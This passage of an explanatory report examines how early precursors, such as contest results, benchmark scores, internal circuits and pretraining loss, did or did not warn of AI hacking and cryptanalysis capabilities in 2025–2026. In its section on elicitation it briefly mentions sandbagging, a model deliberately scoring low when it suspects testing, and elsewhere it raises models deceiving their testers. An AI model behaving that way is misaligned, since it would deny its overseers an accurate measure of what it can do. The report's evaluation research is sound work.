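That is only one project, and Epoch did find that the model was better at judging which flaws were serious and produced fewer false positives. Still, it seems likely that the ability to find flaws arrived gradually over 2025 and early 2026, while the ability to exploit them jumped in April. The August 2025 contest was a good precursor of finding flaws but a weaker one of exploiting them.

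### From the announcement to the attacks

Two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. The model had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). Customers therefore didn't necessarily get the hacking ability that had caused the concern.

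Disclosures of software flaws rose almost immediately. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. In June, these organisations disclosed around 1,500, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. These numbers measure defenders' work but lag behind it, because organisations often wait before making a flaw public.

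Attacks took longer to rise, or at least to become visible. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. On 22 September there was still no rise in attacks comparable to the record number of repairs (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks in the coming months, but experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the number of flaws found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

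Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The announcement came eight to twelve weeks after the rise began. The two November statements don't necessarily conflict, because the earlier one was about exploitation keeping pace with newly found flaws, while the attacks the NCSC described used familiar weaknesses.

The NCSC considered these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency thought the tools gave attackers no ability a typical attacker would otherwise lack, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The attackers mostly used cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

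It is doubtful that Mythos Preview's arrival caused the autumn attacks, because the attacks the NCSC described didn't need that much skill. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open model of June 2026, was 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. It performed like Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks and like Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on cyber ranges. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, open models would have matched it between August and November. That timing fits a rise in attacks that began in September, but the precursors of these attacks were probably the models of late 2025 and early 2026.

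The *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a capability and criminals being able to use it. For ordinary organisations, this interval matters more than the date of the first expert-level model. The NCSC expects that open models will reach the ability shown on Zero Energy during 2027.

### Which signs could people have acted on?

The table shows the lead time from each precursor to two arrival dates: 7 April 2026, when Mythos Preview was announced, and 1 September, taken as the start of the rise in attacks.

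| Precursor | Date | Lead time to Mythos Preview | Lead time to rise in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 9% on apprentice tasks | Late 2023 | About 28 months | About 33 months |
| Contest semifinal, one real flaw | August 2024 | 20 months | 25 months |
| First success on an expert task | April 2025 at the earliest | At most 12 months | At most 17 months |
| Contest final, 18 real flaws | August 2025 | 8 months | 13 months |
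| AISI's record published | 18 December 2025 | Under 4 months | Over 8 months |
| Opus 4.6 released | February 2026 | About 2 months | About 7 months |
| Mythos Preview announced | 7 April 2026 | None | Nearly 5 months |

The scores from 2023 justified little beyond more testing. After the semifinal in August 2024, cheap precautions that were worth taking anyway would have made sense, such as installing security updates faster, but one real flaw was too little evidence to justify expensive measures.

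The August 2025 final was the earliest sign that could have given a careful observer reason to spend large sums. The results were public, the organisers had verified them, and they showed a large improvement in a year on a similar task. The observer would still have had to guess that models would soon be as good at exploiting flaws as at finding them.

By December, that guess was much better supported, because AISI had reported the first expert-level successes. Readers who trusted the report's direction would have prepared for expert-level hacking, but if they also trusted its doubling time, they would have thought they had plenty of time. Opus 4.6 was even stronger evidence, but it came only two months before Mythos Preview. AISI's revised doubling time would have helped that month if outsiders had known about it.

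### Cryptography

Something similar happened in cryptography, over a shorter period. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. It was designed to resist future quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, 112 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that the model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

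Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, cuts the number of steps an attack takes from about 2^128 to about 2^64, a factor of some 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. HAWK was not yet in use, so the discovery did no direct harm, but it was a public sign that AI could find weaknesses experts had missed.

On 5 December, 130 days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* doesn't name the algorithms or describe the methods. The companies don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, though both brought forward their own move to newer encryption.

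HAWK therefore gave outsiders about four months' notice that models might find weaknesses in cryptography already in use. The two companies knew sooner, but they haven't disclosed when their models made the discoveries. They found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third company could too. No one has published an estimate of how long it would take to turn these weaknesses into a practical attack.

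## Why do some capabilities arrive with little warning?

A capability can arrive with little warning even while AI improves steadily. An all-or-nothing score can hide partial progress, and a model may fail a test only because the testers gave it poor tools. A new training method can improve many skills at once, so none of them gives warning of the others. Sometimes nobody is measuring the skill. Very large jumps ahead of trend seem fairly rare in the history of technology, but AI moves so fast that a capability that arrives a few months ahead of trend can leave people with little of the notice they were counting on.

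### What has to go right for a precursor to help

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes three scenarios for a developer that tests its models at intervals as it makes them more capable. In the first, the tests pick up a precursor early enough for the developer to add safeguards before the dangerous capability appears. In the second, the precursor comes first, but the dangerous capability follows before the next test. In the third, there is no warning period, because the two appear together or the capability appears without the expected precursor.

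The first scenario assumes that measurable precursors exist and that testers can detect them before the dangerous capability emerges. Both assumptions depend on the dangerous capability being much harder than the precursor. Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider the assumptions poorly supported, although the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all rely on some such gap in difficulty.

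More frequent testing helps in the second scenario, but no schedule helps if the precursor and the dangerous capability appear at the same time. If the capability appears four months after its precursor and a developer tests every six months, one precursor in three will go unseen until the capability has arrived. Testing every four months would catch them all, though some only just before the capability arrives.

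### All-or-nothing scores

The best-known claim that AI abilities appear suddenly comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On one arithmetic test, models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero until they had 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion, so the size at which one family succeeded was a poor guide to the size the other would need.

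People can also misread a lack of improvement as models grow. Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even at its largest size, 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the model's design or training objective and suggested trying a different design at a similar size. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the major redesign they had proposed. A forecaster who accepted the developers' explanation would have wrongly expected progress to require a breakthrough.

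Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that the scoring creates many of these jumps. Suppose that a task has *L* steps, that a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and that mistakes are independent. If only a completely correct answer earns credit, the expected score is

fully correct = *p*^*L*

For an answer with ten steps, that gives:

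| Accuracy per step | Average mistakes per answer | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

When a question takes ten steps and every step must be right, raising a model's accuracy per step from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three out of five mistakes on individual steps, but the model still gets nearly nine in ten answers wrong. Progress is even harder to see on small tests. On a 100-question test, a model at 0.50 would score zero about nine times in ten, the same score as a model that couldn't do any of the steps.

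Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether such jumps come from how ability is measured, using GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the ability appeared suddenly on longer answers. When they counted the errors in each answer instead, the same answers showed steady improvement with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also produced a jump on purpose in networks that read handwritten digits. The networks improved gradually with size, but seemed to gain the ability abruptly when the researchers gave credit only for getting a whole set of digits right.

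"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which other researchers had identified emergent abilities. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures. That figure would be more persuasive alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that used those measures, since common measures will appear often in any list. The paper's other check is stronger. On tasks where LaMDA had shown a jump, the jump disappeared when the paper switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's stated probabilities are from the right answer.

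Large gaps between model sizes also make capabilities seem to arrive suddenly. The four GPT-3 models that the public could query had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, so an ability that improved gradually between those two sizes would have looked like a single leap.

But many real tasks are all-or-nothing too. An attacker who gets nine of ten steps right still doesn't get in, and one false step invalidates a proof. For such tasks, the capability arrives when the rate of fully correct answers rises sharply. Forecasters can watch accuracy per step as a precursor, but the arrival is still sudden.

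Those earlier signs can be hard to use. Wei and colleagues had already found, on six BIG-Bench tasks, that a smoother measure was improving in small models while the ordinary scores stayed flat, but it didn't let them predict the model size at which the scores would start to rise. A forecaster also has to know the steps in a task, which is easy for an addition problem with an answer key but hard for a kind of cyberattack that nobody has carried out.

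The formula also suggests that all-or-nothing scoring delays the visible rise more than it speeds it up. Suppose the error rate per step halves every six months. A ten-step task and a hundred-step task would both take a little over two years to go from 10% to 90% fully correct, but the rise would start about a year and a half later on the hundred-step task. To reach 10%, a model needs about 98% accuracy per step on that task, compared with about 79% on the ten-step one. If a score goes from almost nothing to 90% within a few months, the scoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

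Some jumps also remain when the measure is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined models at intermediate stages of training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. It replaced the all-or-nothing score with the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and then with the Brier score. All three measures stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) seems to take the most sensible position, which is that whether a jump is real depends on the task and on how the model learns it. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't rule out real jumps either, and argued only that some of the published ones were products of the analysis.

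### The same model with better tools

A low score may also reflect how the testers ran the test. Meta's benchmark *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (April 2024) includes a test on buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than fits in the memory set aside for it, and an attacker can use the spillover. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of them.

About two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reported on a system meant to let a model work as systematically as a human security researcher. Barnett and Thiergart report that with this system, the same model exploited 71% of the buffer overflows on its first attempt and 100% when given several attempts. On a second test, "Advanced Memory Corruption", the score rose from 24% to 76%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI*.

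The same model produced both the 5% and the 100%, so anyone with tools like the testers' could probably have got close to 100% in April. The true lead time was therefore close to zero. Treating the 5% as a precursor and the 100% as the arrival would give a lead time of two months, but that is how long the testers took to build their tools.

These tests were much easier than real hacking. The Project Zero researchers pointed out that every task contained a flaw, which the model always reached through the command line. They considered independent research on real software far harder. AI didn't reach roughly expert-level hacking until April 2026, 22 months after their result. Testing a model with good tools can thus provide a precursor signal, because it shows early what models will later do for people who haven't built special tools.

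Barnett and Thiergart take the case to show that tests can establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything. Better elicitation can also raise the precursor and the dangerous capability together, which produces the third scenario without a new model.

They thought future models might need less help from special tools, since developers would train them to act as agents, but they called this very uncertain. In 2026, changing two settings still nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. A model may also deliberately score low if it suspects it is being tested, which is known as sandbagging.

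How much this matters depends on who might use the hidden capability. If the worry is malicious users, testers only have to be better than those users at getting results out of a model. That is realistic when the users are amateurs, but less so when they are government hackers or when anyone can download the model. If the worry is an AI system acting on its own, being better than other people isn't enough, because the system might use abilities no human has managed to draw out.

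### A new way of training

Forecasting from a trend line means assuming that developers will keep improving models in roughly the same way. Until 2024, they mostly did so by using more computing power, more parameters and more text. OpenAI then trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and scores on competition maths rose sharply. A trend line fitted to earlier models could not have shown when someone would find another way to improve them.

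The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* treats the abilities of reasoning models separately from those that come from increasing model size. It attributes them to large-scale reinforcement learning and extra search while the model answers, which together move a model from carrying out procedures towards planning a strategy.

Barnett and Thiergart's third scenario can happen when a single cause produces both the precursor and the dangerous capability. Reasoning training is a fairly good example. In September 2024, o1 passed the olympiad medallist's score on MATH and the human experts' score on GPQA Diamond. Anyone watching competition maths for a sign that expert-level science was coming would have seen both arrive on the same day.

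A new method can also change the speed of later progress. AISI, for example, estimated a much shorter doubling time for cyber tasks when it counted only the period since reasoning models appeared. Forecasters who extend the earlier trend then start from too low a point and predict progress that is too slow.

Research papers did give some warning. The scratchpad experiments of 2021 came almost three years before o1, and Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that writing out a chain of reasoning helped models solve maths problems. The technique beat ordinary prompting only in models with around 100 billion parameters, so someone who tried it on a small model would have decided it didn't work. The idea was public, but nobody outside the companies could tell how large the gain would be or when it would come. The next method may arrive with even less notice if companies keep it to themselves.

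### Skills that nobody measured

A skill can't have an early score if nobody has built a test for it. *AI governance challenges part 1*, by the European think tank CFG, compares testers to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are. ChatGPT gained a million users within five days of its release, and some of them tried things its developers hadn't thought of. Two researchers found that when they asked it to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", it replied with a definition of the word "distribute". That was harmless, but users could discover a dangerous skill that developers had missed in the same way.

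CFG uses lying as its example of the difficulty. One lie in a hundred tests shows that a model can lie, but finding none is much less informative. Zero lies in a hundred tests is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or about 30,000 lies in a million conversations. Even that limit holds only if the conversations resemble the tests.

Barnett and Thiergart point out that people may not think to look for some skills. A language model also trained on genetic data, for instance, might identify biological threats that human experts have missed. Such cases are speculative, but a list of known dangers probably couldn't cover them.

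An existing test can also stop being useful once models score near the maximum. On the S-curve that Ho and colleagues use, with a slope of 4, a model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty scores about 98%, and a model two units above it scores 99.97%. At the pace they estimated, that extra unit takes nearly two years, but it raises the score by less than two percentage points. A few errors in the answer key would hide the difference. The benchmarks for finding software flaws had this problem when Mythos Preview came out.

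Replacing a saturated test takes time, and the new one may come too late. Models solved AISI's Zero Energy range on its first use, so there were no earlier low scores to extrapolate from. This is probably the easiest cause of short warning to reduce with money, at least for dangers people have already thought of.

### The argument that a slightly worse version comes first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to give more notice than all this suggests. He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already have large effects. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) records his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

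Christiano's argument for gradual progress relies on competition. If a simple change would make a product ten times better, some company will make it, so large improvements don't accumulate and then arrive all at once. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his prediction that world output will double over four years before it first doubles over a single year, though he put the chance of a faster takeoff at about one in three.

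Yudkowsky accepted that earlier versions of a new technology nearly always exist, but denied that they have to be nearly as good. An earlier version can have most of the same parts and still have almost none of the effect. AlphaGo, in his view, added little to existing AI technology but still broke the trend in computer Go. The first AlphaFold clearly led to AlphaFold 2, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but none that flew 80% slower.

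AlphaGo gives some support to both of them. A weaker version came first and beat Fan Hui, but the public heard about it only six weeks before the match with Lee Sedol. Christiano's argument is about whether a slightly worse version will exist, but that version can give people outside the company warning only if they hear about it and recognise what it means.

Another limit comes from Christiano's own reasoning. Critics of his view often cite chimpanzees, whose brains are similar to ours but who have nothing like human technology. He answered that evolution wasn't selecting for technology, and that features nobody is optimising can change very quickly. Companies do optimise AI for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to grow fairly steadily.

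By the same logic, his argument seems strong for products that companies compete to sell, such as coding assistants, but much weaker for dangerous abilities that developers aren't aiming at. Hacking ability may come partly as a side effect of better programming, and nobody trains a model to deceive its testers.

### How often technologies have jumped ahead of trend

The best historical count is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020), which measured how many years early each advance came relative to the previous trend. For example, suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. At that rate, it would have taken 100 years to reach 800, so a new record of 800 today is 95 years early.

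AI Impacts applied this to 38 trends, including ship size, bridge spans, explosives and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It also judged whether each jump clearly departed from the earlier trend, because some of the old data were too poor or irregular to tell.

| | At least 10 years early | At least 100 years early |
|---|---|---|
| Trends with a jump | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 |
| Trends with a clear jump | 16 of 38 | 12 of 38 |
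| Total jumps | 88 | 39 |
| Total clear jumps | 20 | 14 |

Ten events produced the 14 largest clear jumps, since some affected more than one trend. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per weight of explosive, though they may not have been much of an advance in energy per dollar.

AI Impacts chose technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so its rate of 12 out of 38 is more like an upper limit than a typical rate. The two AI cases it examined, AlexNet's ImageNet result and the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, showed no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate.

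Whether a trend jumps seems to depend on what it measures. Of 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as a building's height, 13 had a jump of at least ten years. Of six trends in how well a product did its main job, such as the cotton one person could clean in a day, two had a jump, both of less than 100 years. Six trends is a very small sample, but the pattern fits Christiano's view that progress is steadier on the things people are really trying to improve.

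However, the study's ten-year threshold is too coarse for AI. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimated, ten years of progress would be about five times the gain needed to go from 10% to 90% on a benchmark with a slope of 4. An AI model could arrive years ahead of trend and still fall short of the threshold. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead, which is far below the threshold but was enough to upset plans based on the trend.

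## Can signals from inside training give earlier warning than test scores?

In small experimental models, signals from inside training can give earlier warning than test scores. A researcher who watches the right part of a network can predict when a particular skill will appear, with notice equal to about 15% of the training. Nobody has shown that this works for dangerous skills in a frontier model. The signal OpenAI and Anthropic have published from their own training is pretraining loss, which helps predict how strong a model will be before reinforcement learning but hardly changed when reasoning training brought large gains. Outsiders also got OpenAI's figures about nine months after the trend changed, too late to use most of them as a warning.

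### One circuit before another

The idea goes back to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which studied how language models learn to copy patterns. If a text mentions Ada Novak and later uses the name "Ada" again, a trained model will tend to predict "Novak" next, even if that name never appeared in its training data. It does this with two small circuits, or groups of connections inside the network. One labels each word with the word before it, in effect marking "Novak" as coming after "Ada". The other, called an induction head, searches back for the word labeled "after Ada" and copies it.

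The copying circuit uses the labels, so it can't work until the labelling circuit exists. That makes the labelling circuit a "but for" skill like those Pistillo and Stix had in mind, except that it is part of the network rather than a visible behaviour. Olsson and colleagues found that the copying circuit forms within a short stretch of training. Someone inspecting the network may see the labelling circuit while the model is still bad at copying.

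Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, checked this order in three families of public models: Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2. The labelling circuit came before the copying ability in all of them. After training on a billion tokens (words or parts of words), OLMo-2 had the labelling circuit but couldn't copy, and by the next public snapshot, at 21 billion, it had learned to. Snapshots that far apart can't show how long after the circuit the copying ability appeared, and there is only one training run of each model.

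### Thirty small models

Howe therefore trained 30 tiny models, which differed only in their random starting values, on an artificial language with many repeated passages. Howe counted a model as able to copy once its advantage on repeated text reached a fixed level on two checks in a row. The models reached that point after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps (updates of the network).

The labelling circuit reached its own threshold a median of 975 steps earlier. Models in which it formed early also learned to copy early, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in the worst case it was 25 steps late. Howe had picked the loss threshold with hindsight to give the rule its best chance. The loss rule was detecting the change as it happened, so reporting only the correlation would have made the two signals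 look equally useful.

The training set-up alone gives a fair forecast, though. Howe cites Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), who use factors such as the batch size (how many examples the model sees per step) and the statistics of the text to predict when copying circuits form. Their method makes the same prediction for all 30 models, but does so before training starts. A guess of step 6,500 for every model would have been wrong by at most 900 steps. Using the circuit narrowed the forecast to a 300-step window, which covered all 15 models Howe had set aside for checking.

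Howe then kept the rule unchanged and tested it on new models. It held in all ten runs with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and in nine out of ten with a different artificial language. But the gap of about 975 steps depended on the training settings. It grew by a factor of 2.27 when Howe halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and by a factor of 2.35 when he halved the batch size.

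What stayed roughly constant was a fraction. Over 80 runs, the precursor appeared at a median of 84.3% of the time to emergence, and the middle half of the runs fell between 82.5% and 86.5%. As a forecast, this becomes

arrival ≈ 1.19 × time of the precursor

Howe found that the precursor appeared about 84% of the way to the capability's arrival, so a precursor at step 5,000 points to arrival at about step 5,950. Howe allowed a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the precursor's step, or steps 5,550 to 6,800 in this example, and all five runs in a further test fell within it. Those five runs are the only real test of the 84% figure, because Howe derived it from finished runs, and nobody knows why the fraction has that value.

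If the same fraction held for a frontier model, the first sign of a skill that emerged on day 100 of a training run would appear on day 84. The developer would have sixteen days, which is enough to pause the run and test the model. Outsiders probably wouldn't hear about the sign until later.

### A language built to mislead

To count false alarms, Howe also trained models that couldn't learn to copy. Ten saw text without repetition, and five had only one layer, too few for the two circuits to work together. The labelling signal raised no false alarms in the 15 models.

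This depended on the language. Howe had expected the labelling circuit to form even without repetition, but in the simple language it was useful only for copying, so it never formed. Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous word also helps with ordinary prediction. In that language, the signal raised a false alarm in all ten runs where copying was impossible.

The fix was to require both the labelling circuit and early traces of copying in the model's output at the same check. Neither sign was reliable alone, since the traces of copying also set off brief false alarms in two of the ten runs where copying did emerge.

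| Signal | Language | Median lead | False alarms when copying was impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling circuit | Simple | 975 steps | 0 of 15 |
| Labelling circuit | Misleading | Not given | 10 of 10 |
| Circuit and early copying together | Misleading | 1,900 steps | 0 of 10 |

Real languages are probably closer to the misleading one, because knowing the previous word helps predict nearly any English sentence. Many circuits in a large model will likewise serve several purposes. For example, a circuit needed for planning a cyberattack might form because it helps with debugging, and an alarm that detects this circuit would then go off in every good coding model.

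Signals can become less useful when training methods change. Howe also studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its examples and only much later, often suddenly, learns the general rule. The forecaster that best avoided false alarms gave a median of 10,400 steps' notice under normal training. When Howe altered the training in ways that shifted the timing, most of that notice disappeared, because the features that had stopped the forecaster from raising false alarms no longer meant the same thing. A simpler signal still worked after the change but was more prone to false alarms. Another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice but failed its confirmation test because it had largely detected Howe's own intervention.

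This result is as relevant to frontier developers as the successful forecasts, because they change their methods all the time. They also train each large model only once, so they have no set of 30 sister models to calibrate an alarm on and no versions in which they deliberately blocked the skill.

Howe, an independent researcher, ran the study alone on one consumer graphics card. Howe published the predictions before running the tests, but in Howe's own code repository rather than with an outside registry. The bigger limitation is that the precursor was already known, because Olsson and colleagues had worked out how copying works four years earlier. Nobody has identified a circuit that has to form before hacking, deception or research ability appears, so there is no comparable signal to monitor for them yet.

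### From small models to large ones

A developer can look for early signs in smaller models before the large one exists. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) took models that did no better than guessing on a test and fine-tuned them, giving them extra training on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models start to beat chance at a smaller size than ordinary models do, and more examples reduce that size further. By fitting a curve to this shift, Snell and colleagues could estimate how large a model would have to be to do the task without the extra training.

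They tried the method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of school maths problems. In some cases, it correctly predicted whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. For a developer that quadruples its training compute every year, that is about a year's notice, much longer than in any of Howe's experiments. But a developer wouldn't know beforehand whether the method would work in its own case. It would also need a good set of examples to train on, which is hard to get for a skill that no model has shown.

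For *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the benchmark scores of about 100 public models rather than training their own. They found that a few underlying numbers explained most of the differences between the models' scores. Within one family of models, these numbers rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute, though some families reach higher values than others with the same compute. As the numbers rise, scores on a harder task follow an S-curve much like the one used in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

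Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to predict several abilities that other researchers had called emergent. They also predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent from its results on simpler tests. GPT-4 had been public for over a year by then, so this showed that the method worked but gave no advance warning. To use it in advance, a forecaster has to start from the planned training compute and assume that the next model will use compute about as efficiently as other models in its family.

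That assumption failed four months after Ruan and colleagues posted their paper, when OpenAI released o1. Snell and colleagues' method has the same weakness. Like a trend line, both methods can predict the results of continuing the same kind of training, but neither could have predicted when reasoning models would arrive.

More recently, researchers have looked for general signs that don't require knowing the task or the circuit. Hennick and Corlouer (2026) derived statistical indicators of sudden changes during training and tried them in four settings. As Howe points out, they reported neither a lead time nor a false-alarm rate, so it's hard to say how useful their indicators would be as a warning.

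### OpenAI's loss figures

At the frontier, the published evidence is about pretraining loss. To calculate it, researchers give the model a text that it hasn't trained on and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each correct next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities:

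loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. At 60%, the loss is 0.51. Loss doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and developers can calculate it during pretraining.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly make use of it. If so, loss is close to the source of progress and should be a good place to look for early signs. Pachocki proposed loss as a measure that companies could share, including for setting safety limits, and acknowledged that publishing it would help OpenAI's competitors.

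In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A model that gave the correct token a 50% probability would give it about 51% after a year at the old rate and 58% at the new one.

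The factor of seven is a rough estimate. METR's estimates range from about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The later trend line is also based on less than a year of releases. But even a fourfold speed-up would be surprising, since loss usually gets harder to reduce as it falls.

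### Catching up, or speeding up?

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argued that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems. It could then apply two years of improvements at once, using computing power that had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra and that the largest training runs take three or four months, which makes the timing plausible. gw isn't certain of this explanation, but thinks any alternative should have to be more convincing.

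Anthropic's figures give this some support. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reported that METR thought Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, so renewed progress would be expected to produce a sharper bend in OpenAI's curve. Only the shapes of the curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

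The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the fall in loss should slow once the backlog is gone. If research itself has become faster, for instance because AI now does more of it, loss could keep falling at the steeper rate. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of new training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Ten months of data from one company aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

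Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared training recipes and data collections from 2019 to 2025 in small models. They tested the models on simple benchmarks rather than measuring loss on a fixed text, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data. They found that better data had improved efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. OpenAI's test text is code, so if its newer models trained on a larger share of code, their loss on that text would fall faster than their general ability rose.

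Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) mentions a concern about how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, which changed with GPT-4o. A model that uses longer tokens has to predict more text at a time, so its loss per token can be higher even if the model is no worse. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the curve would look too flat before 2026 and the speed-up too large. Toby Ord, who devised the half-life model of AI agents, worried that the whole curve's shape might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, although OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample was small.

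### The gains that loss missed

The strongest evidence against using loss alone comes from GPT-4o and o3. Lorica reports that their pretraining losses were about equal, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Epoch AI's published table for its index lists o3 at 147, which makes little difference here. In that table, the best score rose by between 11 and 12 points from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. At that pace, a 22-point gain would take more than a year and a half, yet someone watching only the loss would have anticipated almost none of the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

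Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so can't affect the loss. He still considers loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends, but he objects to treating it as a measure of the finished product.

OpenAI's models include similar cases. Mowshowitz noted that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, from early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5's capabilities were more than a year ahead. In 2026, GPT-5.5 was one of the first models to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

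Loss can also change when test scores don't. METR found no break in the Epoch Capabilities Index, or in its own index, that matched the one in OpenAI's loss. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning. They suggested that progress on this can raise benchmark scores while loss stays flat, and that the mix of lower loss and better use of output behind OpenAI's models has varied over time. As Techkoll points out, this is only a hypothesis, in a type of note that METR reviews less closely than its reports. It would fit the history fairly well, with reasoning driving the gains up to late 2025 and pretraining contributing more again afterwards.

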